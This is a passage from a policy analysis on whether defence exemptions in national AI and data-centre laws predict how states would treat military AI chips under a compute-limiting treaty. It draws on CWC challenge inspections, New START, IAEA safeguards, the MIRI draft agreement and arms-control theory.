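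Only the US government can invoke the exclusion, and it alone decides what has direct national-security significance. The IAEA cannot review that decision. Federal departments, including Defense and Energy, check facilities and review draft declarations for sensitive activities before anything goes to the IAEA. A private company can ask the government to invoke the exclusion.

If a compute treaty copied this arrangement, the company's cluster would probably be listed, while the Pentagon's would not. Whether the contractor's cluster was listed would depend on how the government viewed its work. Other states would learn even less than under paragraph 14, because the United States would not have to declare how many chips it had left out.

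The IAEA agreement resembles domestic law in the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors but not the Navy's. The agreement leaves out the same kind of activity. But the United States had no duty to accept any safeguards, so the agreement is better evidence of what a government will volunteer than of what it would concede to a rival to get something in return.

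### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It allows armed forces to use chemicals for purposes unrelated to such weapons but does not exempt military sites from inspection.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, have spent years at military sites. They monitored the destruction of the two largest declared stockpiles, held by Russia and the United States. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017, and the United States finished in 2023.

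The convention also provides for challenge inspections, in which a member asks for an inspection of any place in another member's territory or under its control. The place need not appear in any declaration. The process has strict deadlines:

1. **Request.** A member that suspects a breach identifies the site and explains its concern to the OPCW's Executive Council and Director-General.
2. **Chance to stop it.** The council has 12 hours to block a frivolous or abusive request, which takes three-quarters of all its members. The host has no veto.
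3. **Notice.** The Director-General tells the host about the inspection at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country's point of entry.
4. **Watching the exits.** Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
5. **Perimeter.** The host can propose a different boundary, but it must contain the whole area named in the request. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's boundary applies.
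6. **Entry.** The host must let the team inside the requested perimeter no later than 108 hours after it reached the point of entry.
7. **Inspection.** The team has up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more.
8. **Report.** The team reports what it found and how far the host cooperated. The council then considers whether the host broke the convention.

Under managed access, the inspectors and the host negotiate which parts of the site the team may enter and what it may see there. The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random to inspect or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room.

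Suppose an air force stores a secret radar in the same building as a suspicious chemical tank. It could cover the radar, take one inspector to the tank and allow a test that shows only whether the tank contains a listed chemical. If it refused to let anyone near the tank, it would have to make every reasonable effort to address the concern another way, for example by providing a sample. The convention allows the host country to use such measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation.

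This works because the inspectors have a narrow question that they can often answer with a chemical test. The method would need changes for a data centre, because logging off the computers, which protects secrets at a chemical site, could remove the evidence of what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues still include challenge inspections among their ways of finding undeclared chips.

No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that a failed search would embarrass them or reveal their intelligence sources. Members have accepted the rule of managed access, but nobody has tested it in a dispute over an unwilling host's secret site. The routine inspections at weapons depots are stronger evidence of what armed forces have accepted in practice.

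The United States joined a treaty that allows foreign inspectors into its chemical weapons depots, although its domestic law would not have predicted this. Since 1976 the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on industrial chemicals, has let the president obtain a waiver from any of its requirements in the interest of national defence.

### How the United States narrowed the convention

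The United States signed the convention in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997. Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998. One provision, now section 6727 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the country if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States".

The convention contains no such power. If another member requested a challenge inspection of an army laboratory in Maryland, the convention would let the United States cover equipment and negotiate access to each room, but inspectors would have to be inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Under section 6727, the president could keep them out altogether.

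To refuse an inspection, the president need only determine that it "may" pose a threat. The section does not require proof or a court's approval. It covers both government and private sites, and both routine and challenge inspections. Its main limit is that a refusal must be consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons. A president could read this to allow refusals only in extreme cases, but the section does not name anyone to enforce that reading.

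A private owner has no equivalent power. Section 6726 makes it illegal to wilfully refuse an inspection that the law authorises. If the owner withholds consent to a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The warrant must specify the areas, documents and computers that inspectors may examine, and the latest date and time the inspection can end.

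The warrant rule is easier to reconcile with the convention than section 6727 is. The convention requires a host to allow the greatest possible access while taking account of its constitutional rules on searches. The warrant rule could still block or delay an inspection if a judge found the requesting state's evidence insufficient or needed more time than the convention allows.

The convention already included some protections that governments want. According to the U.S. Code, the United States may object under the convention to an individual inspector. Under the statute, the president must give great weight to a reasonable belief that the person has taken part in terrorism, has committed an act that would be a serious crime under American law, or would endanger national security or the economy. No court can review the objection. An objection removes that person from the team but does not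 stop the inspection.

Section 6727 narrowed the convention by letting the president refuse inspections. The United States could not have made this a condition of joining, because the convention does not allow reservations to its articles, but a statute needs no consent from other members. American courts generally follow the later of a treaty and a statute when the two conflict, so officials who carried out a refusal would be acting lawfully under American law.

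The international duty would remain, because a state cannot normally use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty. Other members could raise a refusal in the OPCW. Baker and colleagues point out that other states may presume a party refusing to cooperate is hiding a violation. A president would have to weigh that suspicion against the risk of exposing a secret.

American critics warned that the provision would encourage other states to copy it, but it is unclear how many have, because the convention has more than 190 members and their implementing laws differ widely in form. Some of these laws may let a minister decide whether to authorise each visit, which could have the same effect as an express power to refuse. A government without a similar law could also cite the American one to justify refusing an inspection.

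Section 6727 is important evidence about domestic exemptions. The United States enacted it after accepting inspections, so it could not have been used to predict the treaty's scope, but it could still affect how the treaty works. Anyone relying on the text of a compute treaty would also have to read the laws each country passed to implement it.

### Missile inspections under START I and New START

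The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), in force from 1994 to 2009, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union. Russia and three other states took over the Soviet obligations. The treaty provided for 12 types of on-site inspection and exhibition. Each year, each side could make up to 15 visits to check the other's declarations and up to 10 to count the warheads on selected missiles.

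New START replaced it in 2011. It allowed 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at sites with only non-deployed ones.

When either government's inspectors visited the other's missile base, the host first told them how many warheads were on each deployed missile. The inspectors then chose a missile to check. The host could cover the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design, which both governments kept among their most closely guarded secrets. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

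The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before pausing them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from working in the United States. The US government disputed this. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

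The end of the inspections is as relevant to AI as their success. Relations between the two countries had collapsed after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia refused inspections, claiming that access was no longer mutual. No domestic exemption caused the refusal. The verification system still existed, but inspectors could not enter the bases without the consent of both governments.

Such treaties could also cover private contractors' sites. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored the gates of a company's missile plant in Magna, Utah, for 13 years. American inspectors did the same at a plant in Votkinsk, Russia.

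### What separates the treaties

The treaties differ mainly in whether they were meant to control the military activity itself and whether rivals opened their own sites in return. The last column of the table shows how a similar rule would apply to the example cluster if the defence ministry owned it.

| Treaty or agreement | Was the military activity its object? | Did rivals open sites in return? | Similar rule for the ministry's cluster |
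|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention | No | No | Outside the treaty |
| Kyoto Protocol | No | No | Reported, with some operations outside the national total |
| Safeguards in states without nuclear weapons | Nuclear explosives only | Partly, because nuclear powers had no duty to do so | Number of exempt chips declared |
| US agreements with the IAEA | No | No | Left off the list |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes | Open to inspectors under managed access |
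| START I and New START | Yes | Yes, with equal quotas | Counted during a limited number of visits |

An arms treaty that exempted military sites would have had little purpose, whereas rules for airliners could work without covering fighter jets. This difference explains the pattern better than domestic law does, because the United States had laws protecting military secrets in all these fields but accepted inspections in only some.

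The two conditions are hard to separate because the treaties that met one fully also met the other. Nuclear safeguards offer a partial test, since states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections that the nuclear powers did not have to accept in return. But those states mainly opened civilian facilities, and many of their neighbours accepted the same inspections, so the example does not show that a government would open a secret military site without getting access to its rival's.

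The cases are also few and unusual. Missiles and chemical weapons are military objects, and inspectors need to establish whether they are present. A chip is more like a 1920s aircraft, because civilians and militaries use the same object. A compute treaty could therefore resemble either group, depending on what it tried to control. A treaty meant to protect consumers from unsafe products could exempt the ministry's cluster and still serve its purpose. But if the treaty limited how large a model anyone could train, the ministry's 90-day run would be among the activities it was meant to control.

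## Draft agreements that would monitor government-held chips

A November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would limit how large a model anyone could train, including companies and armed forces. It has no exemption for military, defence or national-security activity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, so the draft is a better guide to what a compute treaty would need from governments than to what they would accept.

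An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers and coordinate inspections.

### Which chips a government would have to declare

Article V covers any cluster of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold that few hobbyists would exceed. A training run on 16 H100s would also take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit for new runs.

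The threshold of 16 H100s is far below those in existing law. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 16 H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, while the EU's energy reporting requirement starts at 500 kilowatts. The revoked Executive Order 14110 set its threshold for American clusters at the equivalent of roughly 101,000 H100s.

Each government would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to ensure that every covered cluster in its jurisdiction was in a declared facility. It would keep a register of the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to one another, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were.

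Any transfer of chips would require 14 days' notice to the technical body and its approval. An army would therefore need an international body's permission to move AI servers between two of its own bases. In an emergency involving safety or security, the army could move them first and report the move as soon as practicable.

The draft covers ministries because its duties apply to states. Under Article IV, each government agrees neither to conduct training runs above the limits nor to permit anyone else to do so. A military purpose would not be a defence. Article II presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, an AI capable of destroying humanity.

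The draft is less clear about bases abroad. Governments must declare clusters "within their jurisdiction", but the country where a suspected site is located must grant access for a special inspection. If the Pentagon ran a cluster at a base in Germany, the United States and Germany would have to agree on which of them should declare it and which should let the inspectors in.

### What the armed forces could still do

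The draft does not restrict weapons or how armies use AI in combat. An army could keep running models that already existed, including the commercial models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It could train new models with less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. It could also fine-tune older models with up to 10^23 FLOP, but would need approval above 10^22 FLOP.

Non-AI computing could continue too, but the machines might still need monitoring. The draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, so a defence laboratory that simulated nuclear warheads on a supercomputer would have to declare the machine and show that it was not training a large model.

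The most intrusive rules apply to new training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The government would have to submit the training code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors on site would then both have to approve the run in writing. Each country's inspectors could therefore block a training run by the other's military.

The technical body can approve exceptions for larger runs. The draft's examples of exceptions do not include defence, but a defence ministry could still request one, and either the United States or China could veto the request.

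### How the draft protects secrets

The technical body's staff could review sensitive training data under supervision, with a log of their access. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. Article VII also allows the technical body to adapt its monitoring to a site's importance for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated checks and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas.

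Scher and colleagues say that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. They propose less intrusive checks for these agencies, but would still require evidence that nobody was using the chips for prohibited training. They warn that other states might see the different treatment as unfair.

Article X weakens the protection of secrets by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China, unfiltered, all the information it receives that is relevant to compliance. If France declared a military cluster, both governments would see the declaration. Article XIII bars states from gaining access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, which would protect a French model but not the location of the French chips.

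If the technical body could not establish what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors or another approved method would have to confirm that they stayed off. A ministry could keep its code secret by accepting a shutdown, but it could not keep the chips running while barring inspectors from the building.

The draft would allow challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host would have 24 hours to grant access, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. Both the host and the government requesting the inspection would have to approve the inspectors. The draft does not set out managed-access measures such as covering equipment.

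Every member of the Executive Council would have to agree to a challenge inspection. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own military site, although a country outside the council could not. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let any country block a challenge inspection of its own sites. The unanimity requirement could amount to an unstated exemption for the two countries whose compliance matters most.

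Blocking an inspection would still be risky, because a rival might interpret the refusal as a sign of a serious violation. Article XII allows a state with credible evidence of such a violation to act alone, though the council would review its action. The state should normally try measures such as sanctions first, but the article also allows sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware.

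### What the verification papers offer a state that refuses entry

Scher and Thiergart advise against placing AI data centres at sensitive military sites, because inspections there could reveal secrets. A government could follow this advice when planning a new data centre, but the advice would be less useful to a ministry that wanted its model on a secure base because the training data were secret.

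They also argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that is not ready yet. A state that refused access would therefore depend more on that technology. One such technology could let chips report their location by measuring how long messages took to reach several known servers. This method might reveal only the general area of a military site, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it report a false location.

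Another method would limit the connections between groups of chips. Inspectors might allow a group of 128 chips to exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but not to train a very large model efficiently, so the method would suit a ministry that only wanted to run finished models. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to the ministry's code.

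The scheme by Baker and colleagues allows for a government to be the party under inspection. It has six layers, each of which should eventually be able to verify compliance by itself:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work.

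The scheme protects secrets by limiting what leaves the site. A ministry could put its model into a small cluster whose security both sides had checked, and the inspecting side could run an agreed test there. The cluster would release little more than whether the model passed. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined. However, Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until research improves them.

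The layers that rely on people could start sooner. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, so it may work less well in a small military unit whose members hold security clearances. Intelligence agencies may be able to work without the host government's consent, which makes them the main fallback when it refuses entry.

Baker and colleagues consider the location of a data centre less sensitive than the models and code inside it. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A defence ministry might therefore agree to declare a data centre's location long before it agreed to any check on the computing inside.

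An agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, which can be followed by a focused investigation, a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. Their scheme covers only large-scale computing, so it would exclude many smaller military projects, whatever their purpose.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. It starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. Taken literally, this principle would not allow an exemption for a large cluster because an army owns it. But the paper assesses only technical feasibility. It leaves out disputes over sovereignty, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and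 what should follow a violation. It therefore offers little in response to a state that objects to inspectors on security grounds.

Other governments could still learn about a data centre from satellite images without entering it. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is hiding them. If a state is hiding its data centres, they cannot rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The example cluster is larger than that, so a ministry would struggle to hide it, but satellite images would not show what the ministry was training on it.

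Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, so a government with a secret cluster could face a request for entry under most of them. Four of the proposals include some kind of kill switch.

### Whether any proposal openly exempts military compute

No well-known draft of a compute treaty appears to exempt military chips explicitly, although one may exist. A drafter could argue that an exemption would bring in governments that would otherwise stay out, and that the treaty would still cover much of the hardware because companies hold it in their data centres. The second argument would weaken as ministries built their own clusters.

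Scher and colleagues address the same political problem by making inspections lighter and starting gradually. In an early stage of their plan, the United States and China would give each other confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would describe each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it ran on and the location of the data centres. Neither government would have to hand over its models or admit inspectors at that stage. Even so, a defence ministry would have to reveal more than current EU or American law requires it to tell any outside body.

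A government might also try to create an exemption through a reservation when it joined, since the MIRI draft, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, does not prohibit reservations. General treaty law usually allows a state to make a reservation that the treaty does not prohibit, as long as it is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other governments would have good reason to argue that a reservation exempting all military clusters was incompatible with them.

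### The example cluster under the MIRI draft

The example cluster has 7,500 times as many chips as the draft's threshold. Its 90-day run would use about 370 times the maximum FLOP the draft allows for a new model. The draft would therefore ban the run whether the company, the contractor or the ministry owned the cluster.

All three could use the chips to run older models. They could also train a new model with up to 10^24 FLOP if the American and Chinese inspectors approved it.

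| Rule | Company selling its model | Contractor working only for the defence ministry | Defence ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: cluster | Its government declares it | Its government declares it | The government declares it |
| MIRI draft: 90-day run | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| MIRI draft: inspection | Continuous monitoring | Continuous monitoring, perhaps with limited access | Continuous monitoring, perhaps with limited access |
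| EU law: cluster | Yearly energy report | Exempt if the whole site serves defence | Exempt if the site serves defence |
| EU law: 90-day run | Allowed, with notification if the model is for the EU market | Allowed, with duties that depend on the contract | Allowed, almost certainly without duties |
| US federal AI orders: cluster | No declaration | No declaration | No declaration |
| US federal AI orders: 90-day run | Allowed without notice | Allowed without notice | Allowed without notice |

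Other proposals would allow larger models but could still stop this run. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre both prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP, which the run would not reach. But they also cap speed at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second respectively. The cluster would exceed both caps at its peak 16-bit speed of about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second.

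### What a signatory would have to change

Most of the exemptions in current law would not prevent a government from joining such an agreement. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a defence ministry from the Act's duties, but does not forbid it to declare its chips to others. A member state could leave the article unchanged and pass a separate law to carry out the treaty. The provisions in the table would need more attention.

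| Present law | Difficulty under the MIRI draft | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union | The EU cannot make commitments about national-security clusters for its member states | Member states join the treaty themselves |
| Article 12(2) of the Energy Efficiency Directive | The European database leaves out defence sites | The EU removes the exclusion, or states create a separate register |
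| NSPM-11, section 2(c) | It bars outside power to disable systems that American personnel depend on | The president amends it, or negotiators drop remote shutdown for military chips |
| Order 14409 | Its voluntary testing process cannot be used to require approval for new models | Congress passes a law requiring approval |
| US export rules | Showing equipment or code to foreign inspectors may count as an export | The Commerce Department adds an exception like the one for chemical weapons inspectors |

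To use its energy database as a chip register, the EU would have to remove the defence exclusion, require operators to report their chips and update the figures every 90 days instead of yearly, and let the European Commission share the figures with the technical body. European governments would have to ban runs above 10^24 FLOP that the AI Act now allows, though the Act would not need a lower threshold for its own duties.

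Laws on state secrets would also need exceptions. The draft would protect officials and contractors who, in good faith, told the technical body or another government about hidden chips. Their own government could not prosecute them for doing so, and confidentiality agreements could not prevent it. A Pentagon contractor could therefore legally report a secret U.S. cluster to China. Congress might find this protection harder to accept than a count of the chips.

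## How strong a signal the exemptions give

The table shows how each AI law and export rule discussed so far would apply to the example cluster of 120,000 H100-class chips training one model for 90 days. It also includes the two data-centre rules because they come closest to a compute register. It covers bills and revoked orders as if they were in force. The last column shows who decides, at least initially, whether the owner has to comply.

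| Law or rule | Company selling its model | Contractor working only for the defence ministry | Defence ministry | Form of exemption | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model duties | Notifies if the model is for the EU market | Unsettled | Almost certainly no duty | Market trigger and limits on EU powers | Developer |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Yearly site report | Exempt if the whole site serves defence | Exempt if the site serves defence | Purpose-based | Operator |
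| US Order 14110 and proposed rule (revoked) | Reports cluster and run | Reports cluster and run | Almost certainly no report | Definition of who must report | Commerce Department |
| US Order 14409 | May offer its model for testing | May offer its model for testing | No procedure | Voluntary scheme | Developer |
| US NSPM-11 | Affected only as a supplier | Bound through its contract | Bound directly | Separate internal rules | President and agency heads |
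| California SB 53 | Publishes a safety framework | Same, unless a federal contract strictly conflicts | Beyond the state's power | Limits on state powers and a contract exception | Developer |
| US data-centre inventory (2014 text) | Not included | Listed unless waived | Listed unless waived | Discretionary waiver | Defense Secretary or intelligence director |
| US export rules, chips in Malaysia | Monthly reports or a licence | May use the government exception | May use the government exception | Entity-based | Exporter |
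| US Chip Security Act (2025 text) | Location checks on exported chips | Same | Same, unless another provision exempts it | None for chips sent abroad | Commerce Department |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Risk assessment if other criteria apply | Exempt if the decree covers the system | Exempt if the decree covers the system | Purpose-based, with official designation | Government |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | General duty to cooperate | General duty to cooperate | No duty to report | None | Nobody |
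| Canada's AI and Data Act (lapsed) | Covered if high-impact | Exempt if the minister directs the work | Exempt | Entity-based | Cabinet may add names |
| China's generative-AI measures | May have to file | Outside the measures | Outside the measures | Public services only | Operator |
| Brazil's Bill 2338 (Senate text) | Covered | Exempt if only for defence | Exempt if only for defence | Purpose-based | Owner |

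### The pattern and its exceptions

Laws that impose requirements on companies usually exempt the defence ministry. Whether they also exempt its contractors varies much more, because that can depend on the purpose of the work, a minister's control over it or the terms of a contract.

The main exception is the American data-centre inventory, which covered defence sites unless a senior official excused them and told Congress why. South Korea is a partial exception, since a system is exempt only if a government decree covers it. The revoked Executive Order 14110 left out the Pentagon but would have required its contractors to report.

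Counting exemptions alone would be misleading, because Japan's law imposes almost no duties and China's measures leave out all internal use.

Most of these laws would reveal little about the 90-day run even if they applied to the ministry. So lawmakers lost little information about compute by exempting defence, and they may never have considered whether they would accept a chip count.

### Why governments write the clauses

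A government may exempt its security services because it does not want outsiders to examine them. The 1998 US statute that lets the president refuse chemical weapons inspections best supports this explanation. But the United States let foreign inspectors into its chemical weapons depots for years, which a reader of its domestic law would not have predicted.

In other cases the lawmaker has no power over the armed forces. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and California cannot directly regulate the Pentagon. This doesn't explain South Korea's exemption for defence systems, because its parliament legislates for the whole country, including the defence ministry. Where it does explain an exemption, the clause shows which government would have to sign a treaty, but not whether that government would agree to sign.

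The armed forces may also have rules of their own. *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (Cheverton, 2025) reports that the defence and security community has mostly stayed out of debates on civilian AI rules and worked on internal standards. The best example is NSPM-11, President Trump's memorandum on national-security AI. Mondaq reports that it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its main directive on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon must then review every year. The data-centre inventory is a counter-example, because Congress included defence sites even though the Pentagon has the power to manage its own computers. A government that prefers internal rules might accept a treaty under which its own officials inspected military clusters and certified the results, but other states would have to decide whether to believe those officials.

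The remaining explanation is that a domestic law gets a government nothing from its rivals in return. If the United States required the Pentagon to report its computing clusters to a civilian regulator, it would learn nothing about China's. Baker and colleagues write that one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage, and that American and Chinese lawmakers both seem to have retreated from ambitious AI rules for fear of falling behind. New START supports this explanation, since Russia and the United States opened missile bases to each other's inspectors under equal quotas.

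Reciprocity is not always enough to make inspections acceptable. During missile negotiations in the early 1980s, the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union could inspect each other's missile sites at almost any time. Coe and Vaynman (2019) report in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal. It would have given them access to Soviet factories, but Soviet inspectors might have learned about American stealth technology and radar.

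These explanations can overlap, and the EU AI Act fits more than one of them. The table cannot test the last one, because no domestic law gives a state access to a rival's sites. Only treaties vary in what they offer a state in return, and the evidence from them favours this explanation, although there are few cases.

### When monitoring reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree to limit weapons, even though weapons are expensive and limits could often leave both sides better off. Fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state can prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access. But inspectors with that access may also learn things that would help their side in a war.

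In the Coe and Vaynman model, state A offers state B a better settlement if B does not arm, and B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to cheat. B will not cheat secretly if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. W is B's expected payoff once it is armed, V is its payoff if A punishes it, and δ discounts later benefits. The left-hand side is B's expected loss. S is the most A can offer for compliance, and B loses it if the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails and A detects it, which happens with probability τ.

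Better monitoring raises τ, so once monitoring reaches some minimum level, cheating is no longer worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, above which A learns so much about B's forces that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum. If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, some level of monitoring would always work, however tempting it was to cheat.

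The two requirements conflicted in Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office responsible for both his personal security and hiding the weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared inspectors would help the American campaign to overthrow Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996. A state could similarly refuse to open a military data centre because it fears spying, rather than because it is hiding a forbidden training run.

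The missile negotiators later reduced the conflict by limiting inspectors to one production site, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the designs of permitted missiles. This led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

The theory supports Baker and colleagues' view that a data centre's location is less sensitive than the computing done inside it. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because spies could see them under construction. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because civilian factories could switch to military production. Like a battleship, the example cluster is hard to hide, but it could switch to military use as easily as a civilian aircraft factory.

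Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier at government sites, especially military ones, because other secrets may be kept there. Monitoring should therefore be easiest to accept for the company in the example, harder for the contractor and hardest for the ministry. Domestic exemptions follow much the same order. The exemptions may therefore match what governments would refuse in a treaty without causing the refusal, because both result from keeping secrets in the same building as the chips.

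The choice of limit also affects how much inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which happens at a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which could happen at many military bases. By the same reasoning, a limit on training runs above 10^26 FLOP should be easier to accept than the MIRI draft's rules, which cover any cluster larger than 16 H100s and would apply to many more military sites.

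*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies the theory to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. An inspector checking the declarations might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national-security work. AI increases this risk because a rival could store the data and analyse it later with better systems, so the inspected government would also have to consider what the data might reveal in future.

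As a remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what leaves the site. He cites work that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says the idea that this would work against a state is still conjecture.

Another possibility is an independent inspectorate that reports only whether a state has complied. Both sides would have to trust it, and Coe and Vaynman note that the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspections in Iraq.

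Daley also notes that a government might refuse monitoring because it expects a decisive and lasting lead in AI and would not want to warn its rival. This motive is separate from protecting secrets at a site, and nobody could detect it from an exemption in a domestic law.

### How agencies limit the negotiators

Coe and Vaynman model each government as a single decision-maker, but their account of the missile talks shows a division within the Soviet government. Its political leaders dropped their opposition to inspections after concluding that the military's objections had more to do with bureaucracy and incompetence than with any danger to Soviet power.

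Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes international negotiations as two-level games, in which each government bargains both with other governments and with the domestic groups that must approve or carry out the result. A government's "win-set" contains every agreement those groups would accept, and two governments can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap. Approval can take forms other than a parliamentary vote. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty.

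The failed talks on a complete nuclear test ban in 1963 illustrate the problem. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, each number reflected how much uncertainty the government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed on other points. In Putnam's terms, their win-sets (the agreements each could get ratified at home) did not overlap, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

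A domestic AI exemption suggests that the security agencies have influence that would probably extend to a treaty. But the exemption may be broader than what the government as a whole would insist on in a treaty. Putnam observes that the group with the most at stake in an issue usually takes the most extreme position on it. If every agency could dictate the government's position on its own issue, other countries would almost certainly reject the resulting package. The Pentagon, for example, took an extreme position at Kyoto when it requested a blanket exemption that no other agency supported.

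A domestic restriction can also help a negotiator. During the Panama Canal talks, American officials warned Panama that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. An American negotiator could likewise say that NSPM-11 rules out remote shutdown of military chips. This would be less convincing than a limit set by statute, because the president can change a memorandum without Congress. Narrowing the range of agreements acceptable at home also makes it more likely that the talks will fail, or that a government will sign an agreement its agencies then refuse to carry out.

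An agency that would oppose a duty in domestic law can sometimes be persuaded to accept it in a treaty. Putnam uses the term "synergistic linkage" for an international deal that makes available something domestic politics could not provide, which can change a group's position without changing its preferences. A group might drop its opposition to higher oil prices, for example, if the deal also brought more export jobs. Similarly, an intelligence agency that opposed reporting its own clusters to a domestic regulator might agree to report them in return for reliable information about Chinese clusters.

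Agencies could also undermine an agreement by demanding more certainty about compliance. Daley warns that they could use any remaining doubt to ask for more access, which would increase the fear of spying and lead the other side to offer less.

An exemption may stay in force long after the political conditions behind it have changed. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises a 2026 book in which Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

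### Authors on either side of the inference

Tech Policy Press comes close to drawing the inference in a passing remark about exceptions in international agreements. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, suggests why domestic law and treaties might resemble each other. He argues that fear of losing an AI race weakens regulation at home and reduces international efforts to statements of principle. But his argument concerns weak regulation in general, so it would apply as much to Japan's law, which has no defence exemption, as to South Korea's, which has one.

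In Hoxtell's account of the Council of Europe talks, the Biden administration's position on the treaty did not match its rules at home, which is evidence against inferring a country's treaty position from its domestic exemptions. Cheverton questions whether exemptions mark a firm boundary even in domestic law, describing them as porous at best because the same technology has civilian and military uses. For example, a public register of civilian models could reveal something about the defence tools built on them. The criticism in Just Security concerns people's rights, not treaties.

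### An illustrative calculation

An exemption is weaker evidence that a government would reject monitoring if governments that would accept monitoring often write the same clause. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a state would refuse monitoring of its military clusters. Out of 1,000 such states, 600 would refuse and 400 would accept. If 98% of the refusers and 90% of the accepters had a particular clause, 588 refusers and 360 accepters would have it. The chance that a state with the clause would refuse is 588 out of 948, or 62%, so knowing that a state has the clause raises the estimate by only two percentage points.

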